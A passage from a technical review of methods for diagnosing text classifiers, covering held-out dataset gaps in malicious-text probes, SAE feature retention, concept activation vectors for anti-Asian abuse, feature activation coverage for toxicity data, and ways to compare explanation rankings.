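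The size of the gap also depends on which datasets a developer has collected. If several were made in the same way, the probe still trains on data similar to the held-out dataset, and the test is too easy. In this collection, 10.5% of the texts, all benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

### How pooling scores affects the gap

A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and Fomin then ranks all the texts together to compute the AUCs in the table. This can make the probes look worse at ranking than they are.

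Suppose one probe gives the malicious texts in its held-out dataset scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and its benign texts 0.7 and 0.6. A second probe gives the malicious texts in its held-out dataset 0.4 and 0.3, and its benign texts 0.2 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, so each has an AUC of 1. But when the scores are pooled, the first probe's benign texts rank above the second probe's malicious ones, so 12 of the 16 pairs of a malicious and a benign text are in the right order, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

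Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give a real example from news text classification. Four classifiers, each tested on a different quarter of the data, had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. Computing a single AUC from their pooled scores gave 80%. All four had trained on random samples of the same dataset, and the positive label was rare (38 texts), so small differences between the samples could have large effects. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) also warns that pooling can make AUC estimates much too low. Averaging the separate AUCs avoids this bias, though the average is unstable for small datasets.

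Pooling matters a lot for Fomin's collection because most of its datasets have only one label. According to the published counts, only about 2% of possible pairs of a malicious and a benign text come from the same dataset. In the other 98%, the two scores come from different probes.

There is some evidence that the scores shifted between datasets. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. For all the texts together, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. The pooled AUC is therefore probably lower partly because the scores shifted.

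Shifts are unlikely to explain everything. The dataset with the largest fall in accuracy, 25.4 points, would have gained less than one point of F1 from a better threshold. AUC within each of the six datasets that have both labels ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, with all scores coming from one probe. Pooling can't explain the lowest of these figures.

The cross-validation AUC of 0.996 may instead overstate how well the probe separates malicious from benign texts of the same kind, even in datasets it trained on. Almost all the pairs behind this figure are also from different datasets, which makes them easy for a probe that recognises the source. An AUC of 0.996 means that 0.4% of the pairs are in the wrong order. If all of these were among the 2% of pairs from the same dataset, the AUC within datasets would be only about 0.80.

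A fairer comparison would calculate AUC separately for each dataset that contains both labels, once in cross-validation and once with the dataset held out, and average the differences. This isn't possible for the eleven datasets that contain only one label, where a developer can only count errors at a chosen threshold.

Leaving out a dataset can also distort the results by changing the balance of labels in the training data. Removing a malicious dataset of about 10,000 texts lowers the malicious share from 47% to 41%, while removing a benign one of that size raises it to 52%. The refitted probe therefore tends to lean away from the correct label for the texts left out. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this effect by leaving out one example at a time from random data, which contains nothing for a model to learn. The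 AUC should have been 0.5, but logistic regression averaged 0.23.

Their remedy is to remove a training example with the opposite label each time to keep the balance constant. In four published medical analyses, this raised AUC by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Fomin's probes gave both labels equal total weight in training, which should prevent most of the distortion.

A shift in scores is still a problem for developers, because a detector in use normally has one threshold for all texts. But it is easier to fix than poor ranking. A few labelled texts from the new source may be enough to choose a better threshold, whereas poor ranking probably requires different training data or a different model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that tests for shifts directly by setting a single threshold that gives few false alarms and checking whether it still works on held-out datasets.

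### Retention

The gap shows that a probe depends on its datasets but not which features are responsible. Fomin looks for these by fitting a probe to SAE features, refitting it without each dataset in turn, and recording how the weights change. The retention of feature j is the smallest ratio of its refitted weight to its original weight:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight in the probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after refitting without dataset i. Suppose a feature has an original weight of 0.80 and there are three datasets:

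| Dataset left out | Refitted weight | Ratio to original weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.975 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The feature's retention is 0.025. It loses almost all its weight without dataset C, so a developer would check that dataset first for an artefact. Retention is negative when a feature's weight changes sign, which is an even clearer warning.

Fomin flags a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, this flagged 14 (28%) for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The threshold is arbitrary and has a large effect on the share of features flagged. For Llama, a threshold of 0.3 flags 14% and 0.7 flags 56%. The share also depends on how many features are included. With the threshold at 0.5, it was 25% for the top 20 features and 43% for the top 200.

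Because retention is a minimum, it reflects only the worst case. Most of the weights were fairly stable. Across the refits for Llama, the rank correlation between the original and refitted weights averaged 0.89, and only 21 of the top 200 features ever changed sign. Adding a dataset adds another ratio, which can lower the minimum but not raise it, so retention figures are hard to compare between collections with different numbers of datasets.

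A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognises it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. A feature may also lose weight to another that carries nearly the same information. A developer has to read the texts that activate a flagged feature to find out which explanation applies.

High retention can also be misleading. If two datasets contain the same artefact, a feature that detects it can keep its weight when either dataset is left out, because the other still contains the artefact. The feature then looks stable even though it may be useless on texts from a third source.

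### Two types of dataset shortcut

Fomin divides the flagged features into two types. A pure dataset shortcut mainly identifies a dataset, for example by responding to the formatting of emails. A context-dependent shortcut is active in several datasets, but how well it predicts the label depends on which of them are in the collection. For example, a feature for computer code might be active in both malicious and benign texts, yet predict "malicious" only because the attacks in one large dataset appear inside code.

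Fomin separates the types by dividing the share of malicious texts that activate a feature by the share of benign texts that do. If a feature is active in 30% of malicious texts and 10% of benign ones, this firing ratio is 3. The table shows the top 50 features for Llama.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Retention below 0.5 (flagged) | 8, pure dataset shortcuts | 6, context-dependent shortcuts |
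| Higher retention | 13 | 23 |

The six context-dependent shortcuts are the more interesting result because a developer who checked only how well each feature separated the labels would probably have trusted them. One was much more common in malicious texts than in benign ones, but its retention was only 3%.

But the division between the types is even less certain than the number of flagged features. Eleven of the 14 features count as context-dependent if the cutoff is 1.0 instead of 1.5, and only one does if it is 2.0. The ratio also treats the labels differently. A feature active almost only in benign texts has a ratio close to zero, so it ends up in the left-hand column even though it separates the labels very well.

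### Explanations weighted by retention

Fomin also uses retention to change the explanations of individual predictions. The adjustment multiplies a feature's contribution, zⱼwⱼ, by its retention:

zⱼ · wⱼ · rⱼ

The contribution of a feature with a contribution of 2.0 and a retention of 0.025 therefore drops to 0.05. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the adjustment changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1%. The features that dropped out had a mean retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. This is mostly because the formula is designed to lower the rank of features with low retention. Fomin leaves it to future work to test whether people find the new rankings more useful.

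The adjustment also makes the explanation less faithful. If an email-formatting feature caused a wrong prediction, a developer needs to see its full contribution, but multiplying by retention hides it. Showing the original contribution and the retention side by side would be safer.

### What happened when the flagged features were removed

If the flagged features caused the gap, removing them should improve results on held-out datasets. Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, and AUC fell by a negligible 0.1 points. The paper's main text describes this as a change in pooled AUC, but its appendix describes it as a change in the average over the datasets with both labels, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC changed more on some datasets, from a gain of 2.8 points on one to a loss of 2.4 on another.

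Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the removed ones. This is plausible, since the SAE has 131,072 features and many of them could reveal the same source. But the result would look much the same if source shortcuts were only a small part of the problem and most of the gap came from unfamiliar attacks or different definitions. One could check how well the dataset classifier still works after the removal. If it could still identify almost every source, removing 14 features would not have been a real test of the shortcut explanation.

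In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from, then trained the probe. This had a clearer effect, but it lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. The dataset-predicting directions therefore seem to also carry information that helps to recognise attacks. The effects on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4.

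Setting the 22 flagged features in the Gemma probe to zero raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, the best result among seven attempted remedies. The others included giving small datasets more weight and training the model to make its datasets hard to tell apart. None of the seven came close to closing the gap. Retention is therefore useful for choosing which features and datasets to inspect, but a developer shouldn't expect deleting the flagged features to make a probe generalise.

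### An artefact in synthetic data

Feature-based classifiers can also expose artefacts in data written by a language model. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. They reported these as early experiments and asked readers to treat them like results shared at a lab meeting.

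One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and headings. Formatting has no obvious connection to whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10 to 15% of the texts, and most of those texts were harmless. The classifier had learned a real correlation in its training data, but it might not hold in requests that people write themselves.

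The researchers then removed the feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. A developer who looked only at the synthetic test sets would have thought removing the artefact was a mistake, because those test sets contained it too.

Bricken and colleagues also found that adding text that activates the feature shifted the predictions of a second classifier, trained on raw activations. This is stronger evidence than the feature's weight, and it suggests that a readable classifier can reveal a weakness in one that is harder to read. When they instead looked for artefacts through the individual raw activations with the largest weights, the phrases they found had much less effect on either classifier.

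### Simpler methods often find the same artefacts

Individual raw activations are a weak alternative to SAE features, however, since each usually responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE features with stronger alternatives in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on 113 two-label datasets and looked for faults in the data.

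In one dataset of texts by people and by a language model, a single SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human-written ones with a space. This difference is a typical source artefact, since it may reflect only how the two sets of texts were prepared.

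The researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. They ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its output was highest on punctuation. This method treats the whole probe as one feature and describes it by the texts that activate it most, so it needs no SAE.

An SAE feature also helped reveal wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The feature, which responds to ungrammatical text, was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of these did contain errors. Logistic regression found such sentences too. The researchers then had three large language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

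SAE features did have one advantage here. A classifier using only the grammar feature gave the corrected answer more often than logistic regression did on the sentences that were mislabelled according to the vote. A classifier with a single feature has less opportunity to learn the errors in the labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing irrelevant features helps a probe on unfamiliar texts. A language model ranked the eight strongest features in each probe by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one. This raised AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the probes had lost when the texts changed. In the first task, detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it wasn't active on the French translation at all.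 A relevant feature can therefore still fail on new texts because it responds to only one form of a meaning.

Using SAE features for diagnosis can also make the classifier less accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the best simple method on only 2.2% of the datasets. In Fomin's study, the SAE probe for Llama had a held-out AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for raw activations. But for Gemma, held-out accuracy was higher with SAE features (76.2%) than without them (68.3%), and Bricken and colleagues found that SAE features did better on translated and encoded prompts (0.96 against 0.90).

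A developer can deploy a probe trained on raw activations and use a separate SAE probe to look for artefacts in the shared training data. The main reason to use the SAE probe for this, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, is that SAE features can separate several patterns at once. Running a logistic regression probe on general text shows only what activates the probe as a whole, so a stronger artefact may hide a weaker one.

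## Finding meanings that the training data lack

Attributions computed on the training texts can't reveal a meaning that those texts lack, and attributions on an abusive post that the classifier missed are ambiguous. If every word in "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" scores close to zero, the training data may contain no similar claims, or they may contain many that annotators labelled harmless.

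A developer who suspects that the training data lack a particular meaning can collect examples of it and test how the classifier responds. Otherwise, the developer needs an anchor set broad enough to contain the missing meaning and a way to list the meanings in that set.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector represents a meaning as a direction in a classifier's activations. It comes from TCAV, the 2018 image method that Adebayo and colleagues later tested on planted cues. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples, and uses the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. When Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this on text, the results depended so much on the choice of random texts that they weren't reproducible. Averaging the activations of the concept examples gave more stable results:

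v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

where each r is the activation vector of one example. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept on a text x is then

S(x) = ∇h(r(x)) · v

Here r(x) is the activation vector of x, h is the part of the classifier that turns this vector into the logit for "abusive", and ∇h is the gradient of h. S(x) is positive if a small step from r(x) in the direction of v raises the logit. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −0.3) and a concept vector of (0.4, 0.2) give S(x) = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

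The concept score is the share of texts for which S(x) is positive. If a step towards the concept raises the logit for 1,800 of 2,000 texts, the score is 0.9. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

The researchers chose 100 example tweets for each concept. They averaged five random examples to make a vector, repeated this 1,000 times, and tested the vectors on 2,000 random tweets. The method requires the classifier's activations but not its training data, so it also works when the training data are private.

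### Explicit and implicit anti-Asian abuse

The pandemic tweets that the Wikipedia classifier handled worst come from the EA (East-Asian Prejudice) collection, and the more openly abusive ones come from CH (COVID-HATE). The researchers tested a second general classifier, trained on older tweets from the Founta dataset, on both collections.

They also read abusive posts from both collections. A post counted as explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic. By this rule, 85% of the abusive posts in CH were explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from EA.

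The table shows the concept scores along with AUC on the two collections. It includes classifiers trained on the pandemic tweets themselves.

| Training data | Score for explicit anti-Asian abuse | Score for implicit abuse (EA examples) | Score for generic hate | AUC on EA (mostly implicit) | AUC on CH (mostly explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
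| EA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| CH | – | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.86 | – |

Both general classifiers responded to explicit anti-Asian abuse but not to implicit abuse, which fits their lower AUC on EA. Another classifier, trained only on the openly abusive Wikipedia comments and a sample of harmless ones, reached 0.71 on CH and 0.58 on EA. Training on the full Wikipedia set, which has about 35,000 more comments, added only 3 points on CH and 6 on EA.

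The classifier trained on CH fits this account less well. It was trained on only 2,319 posts, and most of the abuse in them was explicit, yet it reached 0.86 on EA. Training on the topic seems to have helped it more than examples of implicit abuse would have helped a classifier not trained on the topic. EA and CH share 50 of the 100 most frequent words in their abusive posts, including "wuhanvirus", "ccp" and 14 other words related to the pandemic. The Wikipedia data share only 15 with EA, all ordinary words such as "people" and "want". The older data therefore lacked both the topic and the indirect way of expressing hostility.

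The CH classifier's concept score of 0.35 also does little to indicate its good AUC on EA. Nejadgholi and colleagues report that 0.35 isn't significantly different from the score for random tweets. This is surprising, because an average of 1,000 scores with the reported standard deviation of 0.44 has a standard error of only 0.014.

A score of zero is particularly hard to interpret because it can mean that the training data lack the concept, that the concept is irrelevant to the label, or that the examples don't represent a single concept. Neutral tweets about COVID-19 scored zero for every classifier. The topic was absent from the Wikipedia data but very common in EA, where it didn't distinguish abusive posts from harmless ones. Random tweets with nothing in common also scored zero.

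A score of zero means that a step towards the concept almost never raised the logit. Most steps probably lowered it, so zero does not mean that the concept has no effect. The vectors are plain averages of tweets, and most tweets are harmless, so a step towards almost any group of tweets may make a text look less abusive. To confirm a gap in the training data, a developer would still have to search the data for the concept, or at least know when and how they were collected.

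### Choosing new training texts by explicitness

General classifiers already recognised much of the explicit abuse, so Nejadgholi and colleagues expected implicit examples to be more useful as new training data. They introduced a degree-of-explicitness score to find them:

1. Average the activations of two explicitly abusive examples and one new post.
2. Compute the concept score of the resulting vector.
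3. Repeat with other pairs of explicit examples and average the scores.

If the new post is explicit, the vector still points towards explicit abuse and the score stays near 1. An implicit post changes the vector's direction and lowers the score. On posts that the researchers had sorted by hand, the score separated explicit from implicit abuse, but the classifier's confidence did not.

They then scored all 16,000 EA training posts and added those with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia data. For comparison, they added the posts on which the classifier was least confident, a common way of choosing new training data. The table shows the best result for each method.

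| Posts added to the Wikipedia data | AUC on EA | AUC on CH | AUC on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 least confident | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| all 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The 3,000 least explicit posts worked better than all 16,000 and didn't harm performance on Wikipedia comments. The researchers chose the best number of posts using the same EA test set on which they report results, so the figures for both selection methods are somewhat optimistic. But choosing by explicitness gave a higher F1 on EA than the other method at every size they tried except 5,000, where the two were about equal.

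The last row suggests that missing texts weren't the only problem. Adding all the EA posts to the Wikipedia data gave an AUC of 0.72 on EA, while training on the EA posts alone gave 0.94. The two datasets may define abuse differently. EA, for example, treats criticism of an East Asian government or other entity as harmless unless it is hostile. A developer who adds the missing texts may therefore also have to recheck the old labels.

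The explicitness score needs no labels, so a developer could use it to decide which new posts to send to annotators. However, someone must first suspect that anti-Asian abuse is missing from the training data and collect examples of it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes how later methods, from ACE for images to SAEs, removed this requirement.

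### Feature Activation Coverage

Li and colleagues call their measure of semantic coverage Feature Activation Coverage. They compute it and fill the gaps as follows:

1. Run every text through a language model and an SAE, and record each feature's highest activation on any token of the text.
2. Count a feature as active in a text if this value exceeds a threshold δ. The default is zero.
3. Give a second language model the ten passages that activate each feature most. It describes what they have in common and rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Drop the features rated "No".
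4. Divide the number of relevant features active in at least one training text by the number active in at least one anchor text.
5. List the relevant features that are active in the anchor set but not in the training data. This is the missing set.
6. Ask a language model to write texts that match the description of each missing feature. Select one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and use the pair as examples in a second request. Keep the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold, starting with the strongest.

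In toxicity detection, one relevant feature responded to questions about whom or what to rob, and another to questions about cheating on exams. A feature for the word "According" counted as irrelevant.

Suppose the anchor set contains 50 relevant features and the training data cover 35 of them. Coverage is 35/50, or 0.70. If the new texts activate 12 of the 15 missing features, coverage rises to 47/50, or 0.94. The calculation should count only features that also occur in the anchor set. The published formula doesn't include this restriction, so a training set with many additional relevant features could score above 1.

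The toxicity experiments appear to use a different denominator for their percentages. The main result, 81.78%, is 175 out of 214, and 214 is the number of features missing at the start. With that denominator, the new texts in the example would score 12/15, or 80%, instead of 94%.

### Coverage and toxicity detection

The training texts for toxicity detection came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. Requests from its "helpfulness" part counted as safe, and requests from its "red-team" part, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, counted as toxic. The anchor set was a 10% sample of HH-RLHF. The test set was ToxicChat, a separate collection of 2,853 user requests. Of these, 7.3% were toxic, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 7%.

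Across synthetic training sets, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with AUPRC on ToxicChat (an appendix gives about 0.93). Measures of variety in wording did much worse, with the share of distinct words, for example, having a correlation of −0.58. But training sets with high coverage may differ from the others in ways that coverage doesn't measure, such as how clearly toxic their texts are.

A more controlled test used synthetic texts for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. In one version, Li and colleagues wrote one text per feature, so higher coverage also meant more training data. In the other, they used 200 texts at every level of coverage. AUPRC rose with coverage in both versions, so the amount of synthetic data can't explain the whole gain. The reported averages rose from 45.6% with 30% of the features to 49.1% with all of them. At a given level of coverage, additional texts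 improved AUPRC only a little.

The gain could still come from targeting relevant topics rather than missing ones. In another comparison, texts written for randomly chosen SAE features gave an AUPRC of 50.6%, against 62.6% for texts written for relevant missing features. But random features are often irrelevant to toxicity. A stricter control would use new texts written for relevant features that the training data already cover.

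The paper trains the classifier in two ways and reports the full method's AUPRC for each. Training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the language model, gives 62.60%. Training only the final classification layer gives 49.12%.

| Training texts | LoRA | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 38.97% | 38.97% |
| full human-labelled dataset | 49.59% | 44.31% |
| best other synthesis method | 58.83% | 45.43% |
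| texts for missing features | 62.60% | 49.12% |

The baseline is identical in both columns, including its spread of 2.74 points, so the researchers probably used the same runs for both. If those runs trained only the final layer, part of the 23.6-point gain with LoRA comes from the training method rather than the new texts.

Comparisons with the best other synthesis method avoid this problem. They show an advantage of 3.8 points with LoRA and 3.7 with the final layer only. The LoRA results varied by about 4 points between runs, so that advantage could be partly due to chance. The final-layer scores are lower, but they varied by less than a point, so they are stronger evidence.

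Every toxic text in the original training data comes from the red-team part, so a classifier could also learn to predict toxicity from a text's source. Synthetic toxic requests in another style might weaken this shortcut, and some of the gain over the baseline may come from that rather than from filling in missing meanings. Other synthesis methods would probably share this benefit.

Repeating the search can find further gaps. After a first round of synthesis, the researchers searched the resulting model for missing features and found 113. New texts activated 64% of these and raised AUPRC from 61.1% to 64.2%.

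### What the theoretical bound does and doesn't support

Li and colleagues support their measure with an upper bound on what they call generalisation error. This is the gap between a model's expected loss on the task and its average loss on the synthetic training texts:

gap ≤ 2C · TV(D, D′) + sampling error

C is the largest possible loss, D is the distribution of task texts, and D′ is the distribution from which the synthetic texts are drawn. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event. For discrete outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The sampling error arises because the model trains on a limited number of texts from D′.

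The next step replaces the distance between texts with a distance between their features:

TV(D, D′) ≤ √(½ · [KL(P, Q) + ε])

P and Q are the distributions of SAE feature activations in the two collections, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The remainder, ε, measures how much texts with the same feature activations still differ. The researchers acknowledge that ε can be large even when P and Q match. They try to limit ε by showing the generator real passages that activate the feature.

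KL(P, Q) can't be minimised directly, so the method replaces it with a simpler divergence that gives equal weight to every relevant feature that occurs at all. This divergence is infinite if the training data lack even one anchor feature, and zero if both collections contain exactly the same relevant features. It ignores how often each feature occurs, although the original bound depends on those frequencies.

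Suppose the abusive texts a classifier will process are half insults and half polite accusations, while its abusive training texts are 99% insults and 1% polite accusations. Both meanings occur in both collections, so coverage is 100% and the simplified divergence is zero. The total variation distance between the two sets of abusive texts is ½ · (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.49. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the first term of the bound is 0.98, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

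Conversely, a missing meaning that occurs in one text in 10,000 makes the simplified divergence infinite but hardly changes the total variation distance. The theory therefore gives a reason to match the two distributions, but it doesn't show that full coverage achieves this. Even a small gap wouldn't guarantee good performance, because the loss could be high on both the task and the training texts.

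The researchers also tested two weighted versions of the measure. Weighting features by how often they occur gave an AUPRC of 61.7%, and weighting them by how strongly they activate gave 63.0%, compared with 62.6% for presence alone. They conclude that presence matters most in their setting. The differences are too small to rank the three versions, and the method aims for about one text per missing feature, so the frequencies may not have varied much. The result is weak evidence about a collection in which one meaning is 99 times as common as another.

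### How the anchor set and the features affect coverage

The anchor set in the toxicity experiment came from the same collection as the training texts, so coverage measured what a small training set lacked compared with a larger sample from the same source. It couldn't reveal kinds of abuse that the red-team participants never tried. For a deployed classifier, recent texts from its users would be a better anchor set. They wouldn't need toxicity labels, because the calculation uses only their features.

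Coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without it. The same method of writing texts activated 81.8% of the missing toxicity features at a threshold of 0, 45.8% at 1 and 40.7% at 2.

The number and breadth of the features matter for a similar reason. Suppose the only crime in the training data is shoplifting. If an SAE had a single "theft" feature, theft would appear to be covered, but separate features for shoplifting, burglary, fraud and robbery would show three gaps. As Lamsiyah and colleagues warn, an inactive feature doesn't prove that a meaning is absent, so a developer should search the training data for other wordings of it before writing new texts.

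The size of the SAE affected detection performance much less. AUPRC was 59.7% with 16,384 features, 62.6% with 65,536 and 62.7% with 131,072. The choice of language model had a larger effect in some cases. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen classifier, Llama's features gave results 1.6 to 5.1 points better than Qwen's own, depending on which model wrote the texts. The list of missing meanings therefore depends on the model used to find them, and a model's own list isn't always the most useful.

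The language model that judges relevance is another source of error. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of toxicity features that the model had judged relevant. They agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were not, and the rest were unclear. This sample doesn't show how many relevant features the model wrongly rejected, and rejected features can never enter the missing set. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the relevance labels, AUPRC fell by only 2.9 points, although the missing set changed considerably.

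### Ranking features by the classifier's errors

Coverage doesn't show which gaps cause mistakes. SAEfarer, a tool that Kerrigan and colleagues presented in September 2026, groups labelled texts by the SAE features they activate and ranks the features by how often the classifier is wrong on each group.

The researchers demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts articles from the standard AG News dataset into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Their SAE had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active on any token. A feature counts as active in an article if it is active on at least one token.

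For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts articles by their true and predicted labels. The user can then rank features by a chosen type of error. Suppose a feature is active in 200 articles, and 60 of these are science articles that the model labelled as business. The feature scores 60/200, or 30%, for that error. Users can also rank features by all errors or by all wrong predictions of one label. A feature that is active in only three articles can easily reach 100%, so it helps that the tool also shows how often each feature is active.

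Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful, and the tool averaged 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Some doubted the quality of the SAE because they couldn't interpret some features or reproduce their behaviour with new texts. The pilot had only five participants, all of whom already knew about SAEs, so it is weak evidence of how well developers would find faults in their own classifiers.

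Identifying the cause of an error was also hard in the pilot. Some participants found features with high error rates where the model's errors seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around the most active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong. An article about a software company's profits, for example, could reasonably belong to business even if its label is "science and technology".

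Showing the full article would help with wrong labels, but not with missing data. To detect missing data, a developer also has to look up the training texts that activate the feature. If there are few or none, the meaning is probably missing from the training data. If there are many and their labels look wrong or inconsistent, the labels are the more likely cause. If there are many with sound labels, the classifier may be relying on another pattern in the misclassified articles.

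Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings are correlational. A feature for financial language may be common in misclassified science articles without causing the errors. Changing the financial language in those articles while keeping their subject the same would test for causation more directly.

Weak activations can also be misleading. One feature in the AG News model responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but it also responded weakly to the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. SAEfarer treats strong and weak activations alike when it ranks features. Coverage with a threshold of zero does the same, so a single stray activation could make a missing meaning count as covered.

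### Explaining why an input is out-of-distribution

SAEfarer needs labels to find errors, but new inputs are usually unlabeled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes SAID, a method that uses SAE features to flag unfamiliar inputs without labels. The paper tests SAID only on images.

SAID trains an SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier and stores the average feature activations for each class. For a new image, it compares the activations z with the average μ for the class that the classifier predicts:

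similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

If z is (0, 4, 3) and μ is (3, 4, 0), the similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. SAID averages the similarity over the layers and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the average is below a threshold.

The researchers trained the SAEs on the activations of two classifiers for ImageNet, a large image dataset. On eight collections of unfamiliar images, SAID's AUC averaged 0.924 for one classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. For the other classifier, the advantage was negligible (0.896 against 0.893). With the first classifier, SAID's AUC was 0.99 on handwritten digits but only 0.73 on the hardest collection.

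SAID explains a flagged image by listing its most active features, with descriptions written by a language model that can process images. The descriptions fitted ordinary ImageNet images better than unfamiliar ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't show where in the network the problem starts, because a mismatch in a later layer may result from an earlier one. The same language model wrote the descriptions and judged whether they fitted, so the judgements aren't fully independent.

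These explanations show that the classifier is representing an image with unsuitable features, but they may not identify what is missing. SAID trains its SAEs only on the classifier's own training images, so an unfamiliar object probably has no feature of its own and activates features for other things instead. Li and colleagues trained their SAE on about 711,000 requests from several collections, so their SAE is more likely to have a feature for a meaning that the classifier's training data lack.

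It is also unclear how well the method would work for toxicity. ImageNet has 1,000 fairly narrow classes, whereas "harmless" covers texts on every subject. The average of all harmless texts may not resemble any particular text, so ordinary comments could look unfamiliar. Comparing each new text with its most similar training texts, instead of a class average, might work better.

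## Comparing two classifiers by their explanation scores

Two toxicity classifiers with the same AUC can react to different words, and attributions are one way to detect this. But attributions also differ between two copies of one classifier, and sometimes between two runs of an attribution method on a single copy. A developer has to find attribution differences larger than these to show that two classifiers rely on different words.

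### Measuring how similar two explanations are

A comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose one set of texts and explain both classifiers on all of them.
2. Use the same attribution method, the same baseline and the same output for both, such as the logit for "toxic".
3. Add up the scores of word fragments so that every word has one score. Language models split words in different ways, so the raw scores may not line up.
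4. Rank the words in each text by absolute score, measure how similar the two rankings are, and average over the texts.

When two classifiers disagree about a text, it matters that both explanations are for the same output. If each explanation is for the classifier's own predicted label, one set of scores could be for "toxic" and the other for "harmless", for example. Many studies avoid this mismatch by keeping only texts that both models label the same way, but this discards the texts on which the models differ most.

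Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. (The formula assumes that no words are tied.)

Jaccard overlap compares only the top of the rankings. It divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two top-five lists that share three words contain seven distinct words, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

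Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, also use rank-biased overlap (RBO), which covers the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pˡ⁻¹ · Aₗ + pⁿ

The sum runs over every depth l from 1 to n, Aₗ is the share of the first l words that the two rankings have in common, and p is 1 − 1/n.

Suppose one classifier ranks four words in the order "idiot", "stupid", "women", "you". The table compares this ranking with two others.

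| Second ranking | Spearman | Jaccard, top three | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| first two words swapped | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| last two words swapped | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

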